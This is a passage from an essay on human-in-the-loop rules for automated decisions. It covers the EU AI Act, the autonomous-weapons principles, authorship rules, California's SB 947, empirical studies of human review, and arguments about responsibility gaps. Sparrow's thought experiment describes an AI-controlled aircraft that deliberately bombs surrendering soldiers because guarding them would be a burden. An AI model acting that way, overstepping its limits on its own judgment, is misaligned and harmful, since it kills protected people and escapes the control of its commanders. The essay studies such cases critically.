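Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is easier to classify because it has a stated aim. Human oversight of high-risk systems must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The people overseeing a system must be able to monitor it, detect problems, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Schwemer and Koivisto think this list presumes almost superhuman abilities.

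For health and safety, Article 14 fails the accuracy test. If patients came to less harm when a diagnostic system worked alone, keeping a doctor to check it would defeat the article's aim. The answer is less clear for fundamental rights, because an accurate system can still violate them. Crootof and colleagues thought the oversight rule in the 2021 draft mixed corrective and dignitary goals. They found it odd that the draft used a product-safety framework, with its language of managing risks, to deal with harms to dignity.

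A person who never changes an outcome doesn't prevent any risk, however much they explain afterwards. Article 14 also doesn't require the overseer to explain anything to a patient, an applicant or a court, though the Act has separate duties on logs and explanations. A hospital that complies with Article 14 therefore can't assume that somebody answers to its patients.

Hospitals have some time to think about this because lawmakers used another part of the Omnibus to postpone Article 14, which was due to apply from August 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates the provisional agreement between Parliament and Council to 7 May 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new dates for high-risk duties. The earlier date is for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and the later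 one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Weapons and scientific papers: someone has to answer

The clearest official statement of the accountability purpose comes from arms control. In November 2019, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms that are excessively injurious or indiscriminate, endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to the principles, listed in the CCW's *Final report* (2019), humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

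The word "since" nearly settles the accuracy test, because the reason it introduces, accountability, would apply just as much to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than any soldier. A separate principle covers quality, saying that the interaction between humans and machines should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. If a weapon obeyed the laws of war more reliably than people do, that principle would give us less reason to involve a human, but the principle about accountability would be unaffected.

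The answerability test is harder to apply. On its own, the sentence about accountability would allow a commander who answers for every strike but couldn't have stopped any of them. But another principle requires that people operate such weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control", which suggests they must do more than answer for strikes afterwards. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the treaty's expert group in March that accountability is possible only if humans have meaningful control. The 2019 principles don't specify how much control is enough, and governments have been arguing about it since.

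The expert group discussed a draft that proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control". At the group's September session, Armenia's delegate welcomed the fact that a revised draft still covered human judgement, responsibility and accountability, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The group's chair told a later United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

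A conference of the treaty's members then ended in Geneva on 21 November with an agreement to develop an instrument within two years. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that seven countries unsuccessfully proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The treaty's members thus agree that a machine can't be accountable, but they haven't agreed on new rules about which human must be accountable or what powers that person must have. For now, those questions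 depend on existing humanitarian law and each country's military discipline.

Scientific journals use the same reasoning in a much less dangerous setting. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advised against listing chatbots as authors, because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors in many fields, took a similar position. This reason passes the accuracy test, because a chatbot that never made a factual mistake still couldn't answer an allegation that somebody had invented the data.

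But the journals' rules don't pass the answerability test, because they require more than a willingness to answer for the work. The medical editors require authors to accept accountability for a paper, but also to have contributed substantially to the work and to have helped write or revise the paper. If a professor signs a paper that a machine wrote, changes nothing, and promises to deal with any complaints, she isn't an author under these criteria. The rules rely on the premise that was missing from the general argument for accountability, namely that someone can't properly answer for something without having taken part in it. That is plausible for a scientific paper, because only a participant can explain decisions such as why the team left out certain patients.

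### California: no firing by algorithm alone

California's legislature approved the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 (SB 947) at the end of its session and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom. He had vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025) because he considered its rules too broad.

The text the legislature approved prohibits employers from "relying solely on automated decision systems" to discipline or dismiss workers, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Employers that rely primarily on such a system must meet further requirements. A person must review and corroborate the decision, and workers have a right to know that the employer used AI and can ask to see the data behind the decision, according to the California Senate's *The California tech bills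 passed in session's final hours*.

In a California Senate press release, the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, said he wanted AI to "remain a tool controlled by humans", and Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the union federation that sponsored the bill, said she wanted to "protect the dignity of work". The bill mainly protects the workers whom the system judges, and the person in the loop is likely to be their manager. So despite its union sponsorship, it doesn't seem to be a warm-body rule, which would protect the person in the loop.

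The ban on sole reliance passes the accuracy test, because an employer can't escape it by showing that the system is highly accurate. The duty to corroborate looks more like quality control. To corroborate a finding that a driver skipped deliveries, a manager has to look for independent evidence, and there is little point in looking if she can't reach a different conclusion. If a manager approved every dismissal and then answered for it, the workers would be in much the same position as before, so the duty fails the answerability test. An employer may argue that it didn't rely "primarily" on the software because the software was only one factor among several. Courts elsewhere have had to decide how much human involvement is real, and California's courts may have to as well.

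### The rules side by side

| Rule | Stated purpose | What the person must do | Who can call them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | None in the article | Intervene on request, hear the person affected and reconsider | The person affected can contest the decision; regulators and courts question the controller |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Monitor the system, interpret its output, override or stop it | Nobody under Article 14; regulators deal with the companies |
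| Weapons principles of 2019 | Keep humans responsible, since machines can't be accountable; comply with international law | Decide on the use of weapons within a chain of command, with an unspecified degree of control | Superiors, and courts that apply existing law |
| Medical journals' authorship rules | Have someone responsible for accuracy, integrity and originality | Contribute to the work, help write or revise it, and accept accountability | Editors, readers and the author's institution |
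| California, SB 947 | Keep AI under human control and protect the dignity of work, according to its backers | Review and corroborate decisions that rest primarily on a system | The worker can request the data, but from the employer |

The last column is the least satisfactory because only the weapons principles and the authorship rules point to a person who has to answer personally. The other three point to an organisation, so an employer can't claim that its reviewer is accountable merely because the law required a reviewer.

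### When a rule mixes purposes or names none

If the rule has no settled purpose, nobody can tell whether it is working. Crootof and colleagues make this point about performance, but it applies just as well to accountability. If the benefits agency never settled what its reviewer is for, it can switch between the two purposes. Her manager can tell auditors who produce the error figures that she is there for accountability, then tell a claimant who demands an explanation that she only checks for mistakes.

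The agency may also give the reviewer the wrong powers. She needs authority to override the system to correct errors, and access to the system's reasons to explain them, and each costs money. If the rule mentions only "human involvement", the agency can provide neither and still appear to comply. Crootof and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can reply to complaints only with "that's all the computer will let me do". The public can blame the clerk even though the clerk has no power to help them.

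People sometimes present one purpose as another. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have a reason to argue that they catch the machine's mistakes, and they may be right. But as long as everyone discusses the rule as a safety measure, nobody has to say how much accuracy they would give up to protect those jobs. Crootof and colleagues mention an alternative that this framing can hide. If errors are the real concern, lawmakers could require better algorithms instead.

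Purposes can also conflict within one job. An agency might discipline reviewers for overriding a score that turns out to be right, but never for accepting one that turns out to be wrong. Its reviewers would soon learn to accept the scores. Holding them accountable in this way would destroy their usefulness as a check. The Polish managers did much the same when they discouraged job advisers from departing from the algorithm.

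A rule can reasonably serve more than one purpose. For example, a doctor with real authority over a diagnosis can correct the software, explain the result to the patient and answer for it. Crootof and colleagues expect most people in the loop to have more than one role, and accept that lawmakers may have to trade one aim against another. They consider giving up accuracy for dignity debatable, and giving it up for a liability sponge probably a bad idea. Lawmakers can make such a trade sensibly only if they know they are making it.

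They propose that lawmakers state the role, or at least require designers and deployers to state it. A company that defended its account well might receive lighter scrutiny, while one that refused to give an account or gave a false one might face fines or a presumption of bad faith in court. They suspect, surely rightly, that few companies would admit to wanting a liability sponge. A regulator would therefore have to compare the company's statement with what the reviewer actually does. If the statement lists accountability as a purpose, the regulator can ask who is entitled to question the reviewer, what the reviewer could tell them about a particular case, and whether she was free to decide it differently.

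## Checking whether human review improves decisions

Evidence from laboratories and courtrooms suggests that human reviewers don't reliably catch a machine's mistakes, though a company would most likely tell a regulator that this is what its reviewer is for. If reviewers did so reliably, better decisions would be reason enough to employ them, even without any gain in accountability. People tend to improve on a machine's decisions when they are better than the machine at the task, and to make them worse when they aren't. Having to answer for a decision sometimes makes people more careful, but it can also give them a reason to protect themselves by deferring to the machine.

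### Two different comparisons

Two questions are easy to confuse: whether people decide better with a machine's help than without it, and whether the machine decides better with a person's help than alone. A hospital considering diagnostic software for its doctors needs an answer to the first, while a benefits agency considering adding a reviewer to its existing system needs an answer to the second. The same experiment can show that people decide better with the machine's help and that the two together do no better than the machine alone.

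Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. Because the experiments used different units, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result into Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

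People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), so the answer to the hospital's question was favourable. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI performed about as well as someone at the 74th percentile of people working without it.

The answer to the agency's question was less welcome, because the person and the AI together did worse than whichever of them did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The effect is small by the usual conventions, but it means that letting the stronger of the two work alone would have been better on average.

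That average combines gains and losses. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these experiments are fairly similar to what a reviewer does.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. These are the percentages of correct answers in two of them:

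| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI alone made 27 errors in every 100 cases, both when identifying birds and when judging hotel reviews. People reduced this to 10 on the bird task but raised it to 31 on the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. Their hypothesis would explain why some reviewers meet the break-even rule, catching enough errors to make up for the correct decisions they spoil, and others don't.

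An agency has the strongest reason to automate a task when the machine does it better than the staff. In those cases, having the staff check the machine tends to make decisions worse. This makes it harder to defend human review on the grounds that it improves decisions.

We shouldn't apply the averages to any particular agency. The results varied greatly between experiments, and nearly all of that variation came from real differences between them rather than from chance. Many participants were students or people paid to do small online jobs, and the tasks researchers chose to study may not resemble the work of a benefits office.

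### Results with generative AI

Most of the experiments in that analysis predate the use of chatbots at work, so they are best treated as historical evidence. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, this time using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The new analysis covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one.

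The pattern hardly changed. People with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. In these, people with AI again did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of papers. The agents may have missed studies or misread their designs, and the three researchers themselves checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed papers, which appear long after the experiments they describe, so many of the models in it were probably out of date by 2026. If the earlier pattern holds, reviewers have less room to improve on stronger models, but this is an extrapolation rather than a measurement of the newest systems.

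A newer, more encouraging result is that combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. In 2024 they had found only three experiments that assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, and the benefit in those could have been due to chance. The finding is still plausible, because a reviewer who decides the same question from the same file as the system has little to add. She might add more by telephoning the claimant, which the system may be unable to do.

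### Overruling the machine in the wrong places

The experiment by Sele and Chugunova found that human involvement lowered accuracy, which shows that reviewers can fail by intervening a lot as well as by approving everything.

The study took place in Switzerland in 2021 with 292 participants, about half of them students at ETH Zurich. They used short profiles of American high-school students to predict how each student had ranked in a national maths test. Participants received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. Of the 292, 108 had to submit it unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust it. The researchers chose the recommendations so that the model's and the person's were almost identical.

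Participants who could adjust the recommendation did so 63% of the time. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 in the group that couldn't adjust it. This increase in error of about 3% is small and only just statistically significant.

More worryingly, the reviewers were slightly less likely to change a recommendation when it was badly wrong, which is when many people expect a reviewer to step in. They adjusted 60% of the recommendations that were off by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64% of those closer to the truth. Their adjustments to the bad recommendations were also smaller, averaging 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the others.

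This isn't very surprising, because they saw only the same nine facts about each student as the model, and nobody told them how earlier predictions had turned out. A teacher who knew the student might have done better, but Sele and Chugunova point out that experts could also do worse, because they tend to give recommendations less weight than laypeople do.

Participants showed only mild automation bias. They changed the model's recommendations as often as another person's, but by slightly less, even though the numbers were almost the same. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found a related effect in two experiments. People judged defendants with support from a supposed AI, and incorrect support affected their judgements.

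Participants who had to accept the recommendation unchanged chose the model over an equally accurate person 66% of the time. Being able to adjust the recommendation raised this by 7 percentage points and made participants more confident in their predictions. An organisation could let reluctant staff adjust recommendations to persuade them to accept a new system, but their confidence would not show that decisions had improved.

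### Discriminatory recommendations

A reviewer who doesn't reduce errors might still make decisions fairer, for example by overriding a system that marks women down. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

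Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a small loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well. About a third decided alone. Another third had a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The rest had a "fair" AI, which ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

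The professionals followed both AIs equally often. On their own, they had favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women as well as Italians, despite the warning.

Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation, whichever AI they had. But they followed it often enough to pick up its bias.

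Overseers in the experiment earned money for choosing applicants who performed well and faced no penalty for discriminating, so it wasn't a neutral test of their scruples. But real recruiters often face similar incentives. According to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That is a serious problem for Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies on human overseers to protect fundamental rights. Designing the AI to be fair did reduce one kind of discrimination that the overseers did not.

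### Judges who overrule a risk score

American bail judges have much more experience and much more at stake than laboratory participants, who have little of either. They decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, often with a risk score and a recommendation to consult. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied these decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges' legal task was to release most defendants while minimising pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

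The NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones.

A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply because she releases more people. To test whether the judges were right, Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest scores. Some of those people had been in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But defendants came before judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved from how misconduct varied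 among similar defendants who had faced stricter or more lenient judges.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% relative to the average rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

But the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Their experience and politics were similar to their colleagues', though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After hearing about a defendant arrested for a violent crime while on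 release, they became less likely to release others.

This is probably the best evidence in favour of reviewers. It shows that some people can improve on an algorithm in a job that matters, and suggests how they do it. It is less helpful to an agency that requires every caseworker to review the system's decisions, because most caseworkers may belong to the 90%. Angelova and colleagues also cite other fieldwork with similarly discouraging results. Hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation hired worse employees, and AI predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate unless they also received information about the patient's context.

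### Michigan's fraud accusations

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer program to identify fraud and set penalties. Some cases involved no human, while others went to an investigator. The agency later reviewed both kinds, so this is one of the few real cases where we can compare automated decisions with ones a person handled.

People often compare a 93% error rate for the computer alone with 44% when staff were involved, as the Associated Press (2017) did. The first figure comes from an early, partial review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the program had flagged 53,633 cases and that the state had looked at only some of them. The agency had reversed 20,965 of the 22,427 findings it had reviewed by then, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).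 The results of the full review are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| | Computer alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Findings reversed (approximately) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

So the better comparison is between 85% and 44%. The agency was reviewing its own work, and it left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. It also said that in most of the reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud.

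Human involvement appears to have helped a lot here, because a finding was about half as likely to be false if an investigator had handled the case. The investigators may have done even better than this, because the review covered only people who had received a penalty and so left out anyone an investigator had already cleared. If the cases sent to investigators were like the others, 85 of every 100 accusations would have been false. If the investigators also upheld all 15 true accusations, they must have upheld about 12 false ones and thrown out the other 73, since 44% of the accusations they upheld were false.

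That calculation favors the investigators because it assumes that both groups of cases started out alike, but the agency didn't assign cases at random. If it sent stronger cases to investigators, more of their findings would have survived even if the investigators had contributed nothing. The true effect of human review could be anywhere from nearly zero to very large, and the published figures aren't enough to determine it.

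The result is also a failure by any reasonable standard. An accusation of fraud is serious, and almost half of those that had gone through an investigator didn't hold up. Nearly 10,000 findings were wrong, even though these cases had involved both staff work and contact with the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017).

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the agency's reasons for reversing 6,872 findings in which staff had been involved. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged the wages an employer reported for a whole quarter over the weeks in that quarter. If somebody lost her job in the middle of the quarter and then claimed benefits, this method made it look as though she had been working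 while she claimed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

An investigator who correctly applied the agency's method of averaging wages would confirm a false accusation. Because the mistake was in the rule, a second person following it wasn't likely to find it. A reviewer could have caught other errors. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 5% there hadn't been any overpayment. Trained staff have made all the fraud findings since August 2015, but that change would have fixed only part of the problem if they had kept averaging wages.

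### Whether having to answer makes people more careful

None of this evidence shows what happens when reviewers know they will have to explain themselves. Defenders of accountability often assume that these reviewers will take more care, and some experiments support this.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability makes people less likely to rely too much on automation. Participants did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They could miss a problem because the aid hadn't pointed it out (an error of omission) or follow the aid's advice when more reliable instruments contradicted it (an error of commission). Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. So, at least in a short simulation with clear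 right answers, accountability can reduce the bias that makes reviewers unreliable.

Accountability doesn't always make people think more carefully. In their review of the research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it is most likely to make people think harder and more self-critically if they learn about it before they form an opinion and don't know the views of the audience they must answer to. That audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and be more interested in how people reached a judgement than in how it turned out.

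People who know what their audience wants to hear can say it and save themselves the effort of thinking the decision through. If they have already committed themselves to a position, they tend to look for arguments to defend it. Even careful thought doesn't guarantee a better decision, since people who expect to be questioned may give weight to irrelevant details to seem thorough.

Few reviewers work under such conditions. A caseworker usually knows that her manager wants cases closed quickly, and she may hear about a decision only after it has gone wrong. When Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and weren't willing to challenge the organisation's guidelines. If those guidelines are biased, making such people more accountable to their employer might well increase discrimination.

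Elections are a stronger test of accountability because voters can remove a judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm when it recommended detaining a high-risk defendant, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra scrutiny led judges to jail more people without much benefit to public safety.

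The judges' behaviour makes sense given which mistakes voters can see. If a judge releases somebody who then commits a violent crime, it may be on the local news, but nobody will know if she jails somebody who would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who detains a defendant on the algorithm's advice is doubly safe, because she was strict and agreed with it.

### Following the machine for protection

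Kentucky lets us study that second kind of safety separately. Judges there could already see a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The state calculated risk the same way as before, so if judges cared only about the prediction, the recommendation shouldn't have changed their decisions much.

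*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that after a new policy introduced recommendations, decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk cases compared with high-risk ones. Some of this increase may have occurred because the policy also required judges to look at risk predictions that a few of them had been ignoring. After allowing for that, Albright attributes an increase of 30–40% to the recommendation itself in cases near the threshold for high risk. Lenient decisions also became about 15 percentage points more common for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges could already tell that these people were low-risk.

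Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would take for a mistake. If she releases somebody on her own initiative and he commits a crime, she takes all the blame, but if she was following a recommendation, some of it goes to whoever designed the recommendation. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since the court records don't show the judges' motives. The judges may have read the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted and thought it right to comply.

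If Albright is correct, human review can have the opposite of its intended effect on accountability. Lawmakers require a person to review the machine's recommendation so that people can't blame the machine for decisions, but the recommendation then gives the reviewer a way to avoid blame. Reviewers had this protection for lenient decisions in Kentucky and for harsh ones before the elections, because it came from agreeing with the recommendation, whatever it was.

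Defensive behaviour of this kind doesn't always make decisions worse. Suppose the threat of punishment stopped the judges Angelova and colleagues studied from overriding the algorithm. About 90% of those judges did worse than the algorithm, so misconduct by defendants might well fall, and an auditor who looked only at the figures would call the threat a success. But judges who had noticed something important about a defendant would also follow the algorithm, and if the defendant's lawyer asked why his client was in jail, the judge could say only that the algorithm had recommended it.

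### What the results mean for accountability

Most of the evidence about accuracy does not bear on whether human review keeps someone accountable, since that purpose never depended on better decisions. Neither meta-analysis measured whether anyone could explain a decision or had to face consequences for it, so neither can show that reviewers fail to provide accountability.

These results show how much worse outcomes may get when humans review decisions for the sake of accountability. People might accept a 3% increase in error, but a 15% rise in misconduct is much harder to accept, especially as some of those harmed are crime victims who had no say in the arrangement. Because the results differ so much, an agency can't estimate its own loss from someone else's experiment.

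The evidence about how people behave under scrutiny is more damaging, because it casts doubt on whether the reviewer can do what accountability requires of her. If she agrees with the machine to be safe, she can still be identified as the person who signed the decision and called before a tribunal, but she hasn't formed a judgement of her own that she could explain. Harsher penalties alone could make this worse, unless whoever questions her is as interested in the decisions where she followed the machine as in those where she didn't.

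Measurement can also help a forum ask better questions. A single override doesn't show whether a judge is one of the skilled 10%, because even a good judge will sometimes release the wrong person. The difference becomes visible over hundreds of cases, and a court administrator could then ask a judge why her overrides do worse than chance. That is fairer than asking her why one defendant she released committed a crime, because it concerns how she makes decisions, which she can change.

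Michigan's investigators show the limits of even a sincere explanation. An investigator could have told a claimant exactly how he concluded that she had committed fraud, including the weekly wage he had calculated for her, and truthfully said that the agency calculated wages this way. But he may not have been free to decide her case differently.

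## Deciding whether anyone can fairly be blamed

If Michigan's investigator wasn't free to decide the case differently, it would be unfair to blame him for the false accusation, since blame usually requires both control and knowledge. Somebody else may deserve the blame, such as whoever approved the practice of averaging wages. But if everyone involved had a good excuse, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody deserves the blame. Whether adding a human reviewer closes the gap depends on why nobody was to blame without one.

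### Many hands

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for what computers do, and she restated them with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022). One is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also discusses. Another is that developers can dismiss bugs as unavoidable. The other two are that people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and that companies own software while denying responsibility for it.

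Bugs, blaming the computer and ownership without liability mostly let a blameworthy person or company escape blame, but when many hands contribute to a harm, there may be no blameworthy person to begin with. Suppose a benefits agency's program stops a disabled man's payments because it has wrongly matched his record to that of a namesake who has a full-time job. He can't pay his rent, and he loses his flat before the agency corrects the mistake. An official had set the program to tolerate small differences between records, because claimants often misspell their own addresses. The tax office had stopped sending dates of birth, to protect people's privacy. A manager had cut the warning period from four weeks to one, because wrong matches were rare at the time. Each decision was sensible given what the person making it knew, and the man would probably still have his flat if any one of the decisions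 had been different.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, a single error seldom fully explains a computer-related catastrophe such as a plane crash, which usually has many causes.

Somebody may well still be to blame if it was her job to check how the three changes would work together and she never did. Without an investigation, an outsider can't tell that situation from one in which nobody can fairly be blamed, and anyone who wants to avoid blame can exploit the confusion. Adding a reviewer doesn't in itself clear it up, because she is one more person involved in the decision.

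### Machines that learn

Any large bureaucracy can have the problem of many hands, with or without computers. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn create a new one. He starts from how we ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine between its manufacturer and its operator. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, usually in a manual, which lets the operator control it. Someone who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

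From there the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, in response to surroundings that nobody can fully predict.
3. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
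4. A human supervisor can't always step in, because the machine may be too fast or have better information, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
6. So there will be more and more harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but it couldn't have predicted this wait. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to improve. Matthias says that when somebody wrote a program line by line, every error in it was the programmer's.

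The argument moves too quickly from "nobody could predict this wait" to "nobody could predict such waits". The manufacturer knew that the lift would sometimes strand people, and it could have put a telephone on every floor. Matthias notices this and allows that a manufacturer who fails to advertise the dangers might be responsible for selling the lift. He adds in another footnote that statistics can't settle who is responsible, because they don't guarantee that the machine will make no errors. That is true, but we don't usually require a guarantee. A company that knows its product will harm one customer in a thousand, and could cheaply prevent the harm, can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know which customer would be harmed.

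The argument also covers fewer systems than people tend to assume. People at the agency could have examined and changed Michigan's wage averaging, so the errors it caused didn't come from a machine rewriting its own rules. Many systems that do learn could stop learning before an agency starts using them, so the agency would have a fixed product to test. But as Matthias explains, people can only infer what a neural network has learned by observing how it behaves. A developer who tested carefully could still miss a flaw, and might then have a good excuse.

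### Weapons that choose their targets

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who should stand trial when a machine does something that would be a war crime if a person did it. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow considers each candidate for trial and rejects them all.

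The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, those who use it anyway take on the risk. More importantly, an autonomous weapon can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

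The commanding officer took a risk by sending the weapon into battle. When an artillery shell lands in the wrong place, we hold the officer who fired it responsible, and Sparrow accepts the same rule for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer would be blamed for decisions she didn't control.

That leaves the machine. To punish it, we would have to be able to make it suffer in such a way that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doesn't believe machines will ever meet this condition.

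In one of the best-known arguments about responsibility gaps, he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons. A just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the people it kills, and he thinks that holding the officer responsible merely to satisfy this requirement risks "a grave injustice" to her.

The difficulty is what Sparrow means by autonomy. If a weapon is only hard to predict, then by his own account the officer is responsible. If it has the full moral autonomy of an adult, it can be held responsible itself. He needs something in between, and he compares it to a child soldier, who makes his own decisions but isn't mature enough to be responsible for them. This comparison seems to weaken his argument, because few people would excuse the commander who sent the child. Sparrow could reply that we blame the commander for using children, not for each killing as if it were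 his own. But using them is a very serious wrong, and it includes exposing others to killings that the commander should have expected.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the argument altogether, contending that it rests on an incoherent presupposition and that autonomous weapons aren't wrong in principle. Even without going that far, one can doubt that the officer's responsibility disappears when the machine becomes more capable.

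### The wish to punish, and other gaps

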